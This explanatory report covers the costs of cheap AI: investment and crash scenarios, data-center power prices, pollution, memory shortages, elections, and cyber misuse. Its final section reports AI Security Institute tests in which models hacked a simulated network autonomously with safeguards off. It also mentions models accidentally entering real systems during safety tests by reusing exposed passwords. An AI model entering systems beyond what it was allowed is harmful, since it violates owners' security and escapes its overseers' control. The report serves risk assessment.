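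Selling shares to the public won't spread control over the leading developers much either. After Anthropic's listing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will generally elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders will help pay for the computing but have almost no say in what Anthropic builds with it.

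Followers also need continued funding. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some of them have other businesses, such as cloud services and advertising, that can pay for models they give away. But final training runs are getting more expensive even for a company that copies everything else, and a developer that needed more revenue could sell access to its next model instead of releasing the weights. Users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but their lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month until someone else released a better one.

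## What a fall in AI investment would change

A financial crash would test both arguments. If the cost of frontier AI no longer matters to AI's effects on society, those effects should continue after funding for new data centers and models collapses.

Writing on his blog as minimaxir (2025), the developer Max Woolf argued that AI models would remain useful even if the industry failed. He was answering the blogger Ed Zitron, who expected it to fail because it could not earn enough to cover its costs. Woolf accepted that investors might never get their money back. But he argued that if OpenAI and every other provider collapsed and nobody ever released a better model, open-weight models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 could take over. He rated these as comparable to ChatGPT, and thought hosting companies such as Cerebras and Groq could run them at a profit on each query.

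### How much money is at stake

The largest cloud companies have signed contracts for years of further building. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

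| Quantity | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in 2026 | Up to $828 billion | One year's spending by five technology companies |
| Future commitments | Over $3 trillion | Leases and orders signed by the five companies above |
| Bonds issued in 2026 | Over $305 billion | AI-related borrowing by the largest cloud companies |
| Debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion | The Bank of England's total for the largest cloud companies |

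The $828 billion comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, and the last two rows come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These sums overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The $3 trillion also includes Meta's consumer devices, which are unrelated to data centers, but leaves out existing leases and debt, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

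Until recently the companies paid for most of this spending from their profits. In December 2025 the Bank of England expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to fund about half of AI spending over the next five years, according to The Edge Singapore. The $305 billion of bonds already equals more than a third of this year's capital expenditure. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in. Oracle, which started doing so before them, plans to have suppliers finance some purchases and customers pay in advance.

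The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is opaque partly because a separate company often borrows the money and builds the data center, while the technology company promises to rent it or to cover the lenders' losses. The debt then stays off the technology company's balance sheet, although the promise may cost the company just as much. The financing is circular because some companies invest in their own customers. If Anthropic ran out of money, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each lose both an investment and a customer.

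On Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, so its owner has to earn about $8.5 billion a year for five years to break even, ignoring interest. If the whole $828 billion went on such sites, it would pay for about 22 gigawatts, and the owners would need about $185 billion a year. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, and both companies spend only part of their revenue on computing. This comparison overstates how much AI revenue the cloud companies need, since much of what they build serves ordinary cloud customers and their own products. But it counts only one year of building, and further building would have to be paid for too.

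Falling token prices make it harder to recover the money invested in AI, because each unit of work brings in less revenue. In October, Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that businesses' spending on tokens had been flat for two months while their use kept rising. The price cuts that make the cost of using AI small enough to ignore could therefore help cause a crash in investment.

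### The share falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6 and then fell sharply. November 5 was its worst day since April 2025. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported during trading that Nvidia was down 9% and CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, was down 12%. CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Amazon and Alphabet, which have large profitable businesses outside AI, fell by only 2% to 2.5%.

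The US elections on November 3 set off the November 5 fall. Voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to curb data centers, and investors feared that construction would slow. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to borrow.

The index fell again on December 4, closing at 24,187, slightly below its level at midday on November 5. This time weak demand was part of the reason. OpenAI's revenue had not grown in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% that day, but the company was also expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and senators had questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips.

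Share prices have fallen much more than investment has. In October Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $1.1 trillion in 2027. After the November 5 fall, the analyst Dan Ives still expected more than $1 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). But he now expects spending growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, and he expects companies to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the US. UBS analysts think construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the capacity due in 2028. If they are right, building will slow down, which is a much milder test than Woolf's.

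### What would keep working

A finished model is a file of numbers, so people would keep any open-weight model they had already downloaded. If a developer of closed models went bankrupt, its models would probably be among its most valuable assets, and whoever bought them could go on selling access.

The smaller models don't need a data center. Willison (2025) was running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop by November 2026. If the model has 27 billion parameters and each takes half a byte, it needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has.

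Woolf's argument has become stronger because open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only about four months, or perhaps eight. If every closed model became unavailable, most users would go back to something like the AI of early or mid-2026. The harms would also continue, because open-weight models would stay in circulation after their developers had gone, and the Bank of England warns that people can disable the safeguards on these models more easily.

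Data centers would also keep running, because most of their cost is already sunk. The owner of the one-gigawatt site needs $8.5 billion a year to break even, but shutting it down would save only the $0.9 billion of running costs, so it is worth keeping open as long as it earns about a tenth of the break-even amount. If the owner defaulted and the lenders sold the site for $5 billion, the buyer would break even at $1.9 billion a year, less than a quarter of the original figure, and could rent out the chips much more cheaply.

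Stopping research would also free up chips. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so without research it could have served about twice as many requests on the same machines. A crash might make AI cheaper for people who only want to use today's models.

### What would stop or shrink

A fall in investment would hurt the development of new frontier models most, though probably not all at once. If OpenAI still spends 57% of its revenue on delivering its service, as it did in 2025, it keeps about $21.5 billion of its $50 billion in annual revenue. If sales, marketing and administration still cost $7.3 billion, as they did in 2025, about $14 billion would be left for research and development, or three quarters of what OpenAI spent on it last year. So OpenAI could probably go on training models without new investors as long as its customers stayed, but it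 could not keep tripling its computing budget every year.

Contracts signed during the boom could cut that research money further. Anthropic's $895 billion of future commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it can pay in full only if its revenue keeps growing fast. It has $131 billion in hand, though, nearly twice what falls due within a year.

Alphabet and Meta could pay for frontier research with advertising revenue, and after a crash they could buy struggling rivals cheaply. Fewer companies would then control the best models, even if the number of people using AI barely changed.

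A fall in investment would probably do little harm to customers who pay by the token, because the leading developers appear to charge them more than it costs to serve them. A company with fewer competitors might raise its prices, but competition from firms that host open-weight models would limit the increase. People on free plans are more exposed, because developers rely on investors' money to serve them at a loss. Without it, developers would have to show more advertisements or tighten usage limits.

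The chips would also wear out. Suppose companies had bought 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, roughly as they have, and then stopped buying. If every chip lasted exactly five years, this is how much computing power would be left.

| Years after the last purchase | Computing power still running |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | None |

Capacity would hold up well for three years, because most of the chips would be nearly new when the crash came, and would then collapse. In practice the decline would be more gradual, because some chips fail early and others run for longer than five years. Owners would also have less reason to retire old chips, since a chip usually goes out of date when a newer one does the same work for less, and a crash would mean fewer newer ones. Nobody expects purchases to stop completely, but even a crash that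 halted them for a year or two would do little harm to existing services.

### Railways, fiber and chips

People who expect AI to outlast a crash often point to railways. During the British Railway Mania, share prices peaked in 1845 and lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology booms, argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have foreseen their losses, because reliable figures already showed there would be too little traffic to pay them back.

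Britain's railway network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, and most of the new track opened after share prices had peaked. Investors had typically paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it, so money kept going into construction while prices fell. The cloud companies' $3 trillion of leases and orders could similarly keep data centers opening for years after a crash.

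A planner would have chosen different railways from the ones that survived. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economic historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network of about 13,000 miles that he thinks would have served Britain as well as the 20,000 miles it had by 1914. An AI crash would similarly leave behind whatever investors had paid for during the boom, including many models built mainly for programmers.

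The fiber bust is more recent and closer in subject. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, partly because many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002. A new investor then got 61.5% of the company for $250 million, which valued the whole company at less than 2% of its listed assets. The cables still worked, and later internet companies could use them cheaply.

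Unused chips would not hold their value until demand recovered, as unused fiber could. Fiber lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, so a cable that nobody used in 2002 could still be valuable in 2010. A chip that loses 28% of its value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, is worth less than 4% of its price after ten years, even if nobody has used it. Servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning a data center and running costs for about 10%, which leaves at most 30% for things that might last as long as track or cable, such as buildings and power connections.

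The AI boom also differs from the fiber boom in that customers are using most of what companies have built. Chip rents rose for much of 2026, although there were signs of unsold servers by late November. If AI shares crashed because lenders had become nervous, there might be no large stock of idle chips for later users to buy cheaply. Existing models, unlike the hardware, don't wear out, but they would slowly become less useful because they have no information about events after their training unless someone supplies it.

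### Who would lose the money

Shareholders would lose first. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. In 2025 the Bank of England's *All chips in!* found that the typical AI share cost 31 times the company's expected yearly earnings, compared with 19 times for the broader market. At 19 times the same expected earnings, the typical AI share would be worth 39% less.

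Company profits don't yet show the full cost of the chips. *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* (Lair, 2026) explains that this cost is deducted from profits as the equipment depreciates. A company that spends $10 billion on chips and spreads the cost evenly over five years still has $6 billion on its books after two years. If a crash then made the chips worth only $2 billion, shareholders would face a $4 billion loss at once.

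Many shareholders in AI companies are ordinary savers. A pension fund that buys the whole market owns a lot of Nvidia and Microsoft, even if its members never chose to invest in AI. If such a fund had 30% of its money in AI shares and they lost 39%, its members would lose about 12% of their savings in the fund. Someone close to retirement would have little time to make that up. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that a sharp fall in share prices could reduce the wealth of British households, which would probably make them spend less.

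How far the damage spreads depends heavily on debt. The economic historians William Quinn and John Turner argue in *Boom and Bust* (2020) that bubbles do most harm when banks have lent heavily to finance them. If people bought AI shares with their own money, a fall in the price would hurt the owners. If borrowers such as CoreWeave defaulted, the losses would pass to bondholders, private lenders and perhaps banks, which might then lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. So far the Bank of England has found only limited effects on other markets, and it considers British banks resilient. But it thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, a crash would give households and governments some relief from higher borrowing costs.

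Utilities and towns have less protection, because they often have to spend money before a data center opens. Suppose a town borrows $50 million for roads and water pipes and expects $6 million a year in taxes from the finished site. If the developer walks away, the town still has to repay the loan, through higher taxes or worse services. A utility that has built a power line for the site faces a similar loss and may pass it on to its other customers. A town loses far less when a company drops a site before construction starts than when it abandons one half-built, and Ives's 10% doesn't distinguish between the two.

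## Who pays for the power, land and hardware

A town or a utility can lose money when a developer abandons a data center, but even finished data centers leave people with higher electricity bills, dirtier air and more expensive phones. AI users see little of this in the price, because even a long agent job uses only a few cents' worth of electricity.

### How much electricity a request uses

The best measurement of a chatbot's energy use comes from Google, which metered the machines that run its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. That figure includes cooling and idle machines as well as the AI chips. Counting only the active chips would have given 0.10 Wh. At 0.24 Wh, a hundred prompts a day for a year would use about 9 kilowatt-hours,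 which costs an American household roughly $1.50.

Published estimates of the energy used for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 estimates of the energy that AI tasks use and adjusted them to count the same equipment. The lowest chat figure came from a very small model and the highest from guesswork in 2023. Five estimates for ordinary chatbots fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, so the figure for chat is fairly well settled, though other tasks use far more energy.

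| Task | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 |

The agent figures are the least certain, because they come from two people's own logs. One of them, Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher at the payments company Stripe, typed 1,138 prompts into Anthropic's coding agent over eight weeks. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports that these set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached input. Hausfather converted the tokens into energy by three published methods and got between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours, with a best guess of 170, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. Most of the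 uncertainty comes from the cached input, because no provider discloses how much energy reusing stored text takes.

The other log, from Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), gives only 41 Wh for a median session, but his sessions were much shorter. Couch estimated that a million tokens take 390 Wh as new input, 39 Wh as cached input and 1,950 Wh as output. On those figures, the 50-call agent job from earlier uses 39 + 96 + 39 = 174 Wh. That electricity costs about 3 cents at household rates, while the customer pays $2.29 for the job on Fable 5.2.

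Researchers can directly measure how much energy open-weight models use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports on an agent that used a 27-billion-parameter model to attempt 50 software repairs. The whole machine drew 1,406 watts on average. Its two AI chips accounted for 56% of that, and its ordinary processors for another 24%, probably in part because an agent spends time running programs and tests. Metering only the AI chips would therefore miss almost half the energy. The agent worked on one task at a time, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about the energy per task in a data center that serves hundreds of users at once.

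### From requests to power stations

A billion chat messages a day, at 0.34 Wh each, need about 14 megawatts (MW) of power. The world's data centers drew about 55,000 MW on average in 2025, almost 4,000 times as much. AI as a whole still uses less than half of that total. The consulting firm Gartner expects servers built for AI to use 31% of data-center electricity in 2026, according to Bahi.

Agents could change that quickly. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks and sent twenty chat messages a day, Bahi calculates, they would use 63,000 MW, about as much as all data centers use now. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it ignores gains in efficiency. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But it also finds that agents and video can use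 hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text request, so total use has kept rising, as the rebound effect would suggest.

| Forecaster | Area | Recent use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Gartner | World | 447 TWh in 2025 | Over 1,200 TWh in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |

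Data centers' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, while total electricity use grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA forecast implies slower growth of about 14% a year from here, partly because chips, turbines and grid connections are in short supply.

Data centers would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity by 2030. In the US, they used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Because data centers also cluster in a few places, some regional grids come under strain long before the global electricity supply does.

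### How one auction price reaches every bill

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states between New Jersey and northern Illinois. It pays power plants for the electricity they produce and for capacity, meaning a promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally three years ahead. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, then pays all of them the price of the highest offer it accepted.

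Suppose customers need 100,000 MW, and the highest offer needed to supply it is $50 per megawatt per day. If that offer sets the price for everyone, the yearly cost is 100,000 × $50 × 365 = $1.8 billion. Data centers add 5,000 MW of demand, which can only be met by plants offered at $250. Everyone's price rises to $250, and the yearly cost becomes 105,000 × $250 × 365 = $9.6 billion. The data centers pay about $0.5 billion for their 5,000 MW. The other customers pay $9.1 billion, five times as much as before, for the same capacity. Most of the extra money goes to plants that would have been available anyway.

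PJM's real prices rose even more steeply. The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and the last column applies them to a household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak times.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Household's monthly share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.64 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $24.63 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $30.04 |
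| 2027 | $333.44 | $30.43 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $29.66 |

In the latest auction, in July, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW:

138,318 × $325 × 365 = $16.4 billion.

The capacity PJM bought for $16.4 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion at the 2024 price. PJM points out that customers won't pay the full $16.4 billion, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts. New plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW, or 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought.

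The last three prices are all at a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72, according to OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*, and the same capacity would have cost $28 billion. But the auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard, so customers will pay less and face a greater risk of blackouts.

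### How much of this is due to data centers

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), compared the charges with what they would have been without data centers. It attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38.2%, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion, or 46.2%. Under the table's assumptions, 38.2% of the 2028 price is about $11 a month for a household.

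Other estimates are of similar size. *‘People really effing hate data centers’* (Gioino, 2026) cites the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, which put the effect of the 2025 price at roughly $16 a month in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland. When the 2026 price came out, PJM (2025) expected it to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%. That estimate looks much smaller, but it covers only the rise from $270 to $329 and leaves out the ninefold jump the year before.

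Many of the data centers behind these charges don't exist yet. PJM buys capacity to meet utilities' demand forecasts, which include projects that developers may never build. In the auction before the latest one, forecasts of such projects raised prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Its headline claim that the forecasts cost customers $47 billion over three years can't be right, because that is about the whole capacity bill for the three auctions before July, and the monitor attributes roughly half of that bill to data centers.

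Since then, utilities have lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned a "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to cover its shortfall, but it may now need as little as 630 MW, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If the lower forecasts are right, customers have already committed to paying scarcity prices for a shortage that was mostly a forecasting error.

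Data centers are also only one reason power in the region costs more. In the first seven months of 2026, the wholesale price in PJM rose 46%, from $79.57 to $116.53 per megawatt-hour. Data centers accounted for $10.48 of the new price through the capacity market, according to Utility Dive (2026). Even if all of that were new, it would explain only 28% of the rise. Monitoring Analytics (2026) showed in August that fuel accounted for 35% of the increase in the price of the electricity itself, and that 45% came from a penalty PJM's software adds when a power line reaches its limit. Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM often applies this penalty wrongly. Data centers probably also add something to energy and transmission prices, which the $10.48 doesn't include.

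### Why data centers keep buying

High capacity prices do little to make AI companies cut back. At $325 per megawatt per day, capacity for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $119 million a year. Such a site has to earn about $8.5 billion a year to break even, so the capacity charge is 1.4% of its costs. At the 2024 price it was 0.1%. A price rise that adds $27 a month to a household's bill is small relative to the data center's costs. If PJM relied on price alone to balance supply and demand, households and factories would cut back long before data centers did.

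Grid upgrades can also shift costs to other customers. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a line and a substation for one data center, and recovers the money from all customers in proportion to their use. If the data center accounts for a tenth of that use, it pays $10 million and everybody else pays $90 million for equipment they don't need. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in 2025 that customers in seven PJM states would pay more than $4 billion for connections of this kind that utilities began in 2024. So far this has had a smaller effect than the capacity auctions. In the first quarter of 2026, PJM's capacity costs rose 398% and its transmission costs about 5%, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*.

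### When a new customer lowers bills

Data centers can also make electricity cheaper for everybody else. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the price of each one includes 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility can serve it with spare equipment, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for all customers. If the utility must spend another $200 million a year, the cost stays at 10 cents, and at $400 million it rises to 11.7 cents. Bills fall only if the data center adds less to fixed costs than it contributes.

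Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, US states where electricity demand grew tended to see smaller price increases than states where it shrank. In some of the states with growing demand, prices fell after adjusting for inflation. Many grids had spare capacity in those years. According to the IEA, extra demand can lower prices where supply is plentiful but tends to raise them where supply is tight.

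When PJM's capacity price was $28.92, it had plants to spare, and a new data center would have helped pay for them. PJM has since failed to buy enough capacity in two auctions in a row, so another data center would make the shortage worse. Even when there are plants to spare, a new data center helps only if it stays long enough to pay its share.

### Charging data centers for what they cause

Some utilities now have special rates, or tariffs, that address the risk of a customer leaving early. Ohio's regulator approved one of the best known, for AEP Ohio, in July 2025. It requires new data centers that request more than 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they requested for up to 12 years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio later reported that data center requests had fallen from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. This suggests that more than half of the earlier requests were speculative, the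 same problem that pushes up PJM's forecasts.

This tariff covers AEP Ohio's lines and doesn't directly affect the price in PJM's capacity auction, which all customers still share. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to either arrange their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. In the earlier example, the data centers would then pay $250 for their 5,000 MW, and everyone else would keep paying $50.

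PJM has been slow to change. It asked FERC to approve its backstop purchase over the summer, but the regulator accepted only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM then postponed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM had said the plan would work only if the states protected ordinary customers from the costs (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

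### Gas turbines and cooling water

A data center that generates its own power puts less pressure on its neighbors' electricity bills but may pollute their air. The IEA expects 15,000 to 27,000 MW of gas generation at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Operators have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need, to keep the power on when a turbine fails.

The Colossus data center in Memphis shows what can go wrong. Elon Musk's company xAI opened it in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines without an air pollution permit, because it regarded the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, counted 35 turbines from the air and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, near mostly Black neighborhoods in a county that already had bad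 air. City tests that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The county then issued a permit for 15 turbines. Anthropic rents the site and now serves customers worldwide from it.

In *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated the health costs of all US data centers. They added up the pollution from backup generators, power plants and chip factories, then used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate how it spreads between counties, how many people it makes ill or kills, and the monetary value of those losses. They concluded that the cost could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030, with about 1,300 early deaths. If data centers used 500 TWh that year, the damage would be 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.7 cents for the 50-call agent job.

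The estimate is rough because the agency designed its model for quick comparisons and simplified how air moves. It also depends on how much electricity data centers will use, and forecasts of that differ almost twofold. Technology companies object that such estimates ignore the clean power they pay for. That is a fair point about the national total, but a solar farm in another state doesn't improve the air for people who live next to a turbine.

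Water use is also tiny per request but large in particular places. Google's median prompt uses 0.26 milliliters, about five drops, not counting the water that power plants use. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water and enough for about 5 trillion prompts at Google's median rate. Residents learned this only after the city spent a year in court trying to keep the figure from a newspaper. Those data centers were running before ChatGPT existed, so this case is about data centers in general.

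### Memory chips and the price of a phone

AI also competes with phones and computers for memory chips. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The companies that make it also make the memory in phones, so they can make more of one only by making less of the other or by building new factories, which takes years.

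The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of available memory capacity. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026, IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%. It expects companies to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

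The 29% probably overstates how much the price of any particular phone has risen, because the average also goes up when cheap phones disappear. If a shop sells two phones at $150 and three at $500, the average is $360. If it stops selling one of the cheap ones, the average rises about 15% to $412.50, though no price has changed. Losing the $150 phone still matters to the person who wanted it, who is likely to be poor and may have no other way to get online and use a free chatbot. Of all the costs in this section, the memory shortage probably spreads the furthest, since it affects buyers in countries with hardly any data centers.

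### The elections of November 2026

US electricity costs rose about 5% in the year before the elections, according to ABC News, and many voters blamed data centers. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after promising "no rate hikes" and holding a rally at the site of a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers." Gioino reports that Republicans had also moved toward restricting data centers by the end of the campaign. El-Sayed's opponent supported a one-year halt to new data centers, and both candidates for governor of Ohio also proposed halts.

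Voters in ten states voted on 41 local and state measures about data centers and approved dozens of restrictions, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026). At least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or other limits, including Sunbury, which aimed its ban at a planned Amazon site. In a poll by the news outlet Heatmap, more than 70% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their area, most often because of electricity prices. A Consumer Reports survey found 84% support for charging large electricity users a separate rate.

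Local bans protect residents from noise, turbines and the loss of land, but they won't lower electricity bills much. If Amazon moves its project from Sunbury to Pennsylvania or Virginia, the project will still count toward demand in the same PJM auction. Bills would fall only if companies built outside PJM or not at all, and not building would make computing scarcer. In *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (2026), Gioino describes this as the Democrats' dilemma, because the investment they promised to rein in is also helping to drive the economy.

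The winners can't do much about the next few years either, because PJM has already set its capacity prices until May 2029, at or near the cap. Its next auction, for the year after that, is due in December 2026 and is the last that the agreed cap covers.

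## How cheap AI changes misuse, jobs and wages

Producing AI raises electricity bills and worsens air pollution. People's use of AI causes other harms, which can grow as it gets cheaper. Lower prices help criminals as well as accountants, and an employer who can buy an hour's work from AI for a few dollars has less reason to pay a person for it.

### Which targets are worth attacking

A criminal who attacks computer networks for money has to cover the cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, G the money a success brings in, and k the other costs of a success, such as moving the money and risking prison. An attack is worth trying when

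G > c/p + k.

Suppose an attempt takes a skilled person 20 hours at $120 an hour, or $2,400, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. The table shows how much a target has to be worth to cover the cost of trying if AI can make the same attempt for $168, or for nothing.

| Other costs per success | Skilled person, $2,400 per attempt | AI, $168 per attempt | Free AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $49,000 | $4,360 | $1,000 |
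| $20,000 | $68,000 | $23,360 | $20,000 |

In the first row, cheap AI makes it worthwhile to attack dentists' offices and small schools, which far outnumber large companies. It matters less in the second row, because most of the criminal's remaining costs are not for computing. It also matters less to honest firms when checking the AI's output costs them more than inference.

Cheap AI also lets more people carry out attacks. Attackers used to need years of training, however few attacks they planned. The hardest tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, normally require ten or more years of experience. Someone who would never train that long to carry out one attack might pay $168 to do it. Fraud also takes less skill now. Epoch AI found that American adults recognize images from early versions of the image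 generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicts in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that attackers will keep much the same goals but will very probably work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

### What a $168 break-in shows

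The $168 comes from a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute built with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on it with a security firm, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which would buy 84 minutes of the skilled person's time.

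| Model | Release | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost of a success fell by 61% between the two Astra models. The larger change came between June and September, when the job went from impossible for OpenAI's best public model to costing a few hundred dollars. Better models caused that change, and cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have produced it.

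The test conditions favored the models. The AI Security Institute (December 2026) switched off the models' safeguards and warned that the results don't describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If defenders stopped 99 attempts in 100, a success would cost $16,800 on average at $168 per attempt, which a gang expecting a six-figure ransom could still afford.

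Some targets also seem to be out of reach. The security company Irregular tested the earlier Astra model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

But many real networks are probably easier to enter than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four leading developers accidentally got into real systems during safety tests last summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

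### Whether attacks have risen

Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults in June and September whether they had experienced a cyber incident, and found no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5. The polls use a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, which is better than asking volunteers. The October round surveyed 2,015 people (Epoch AI, 2026).

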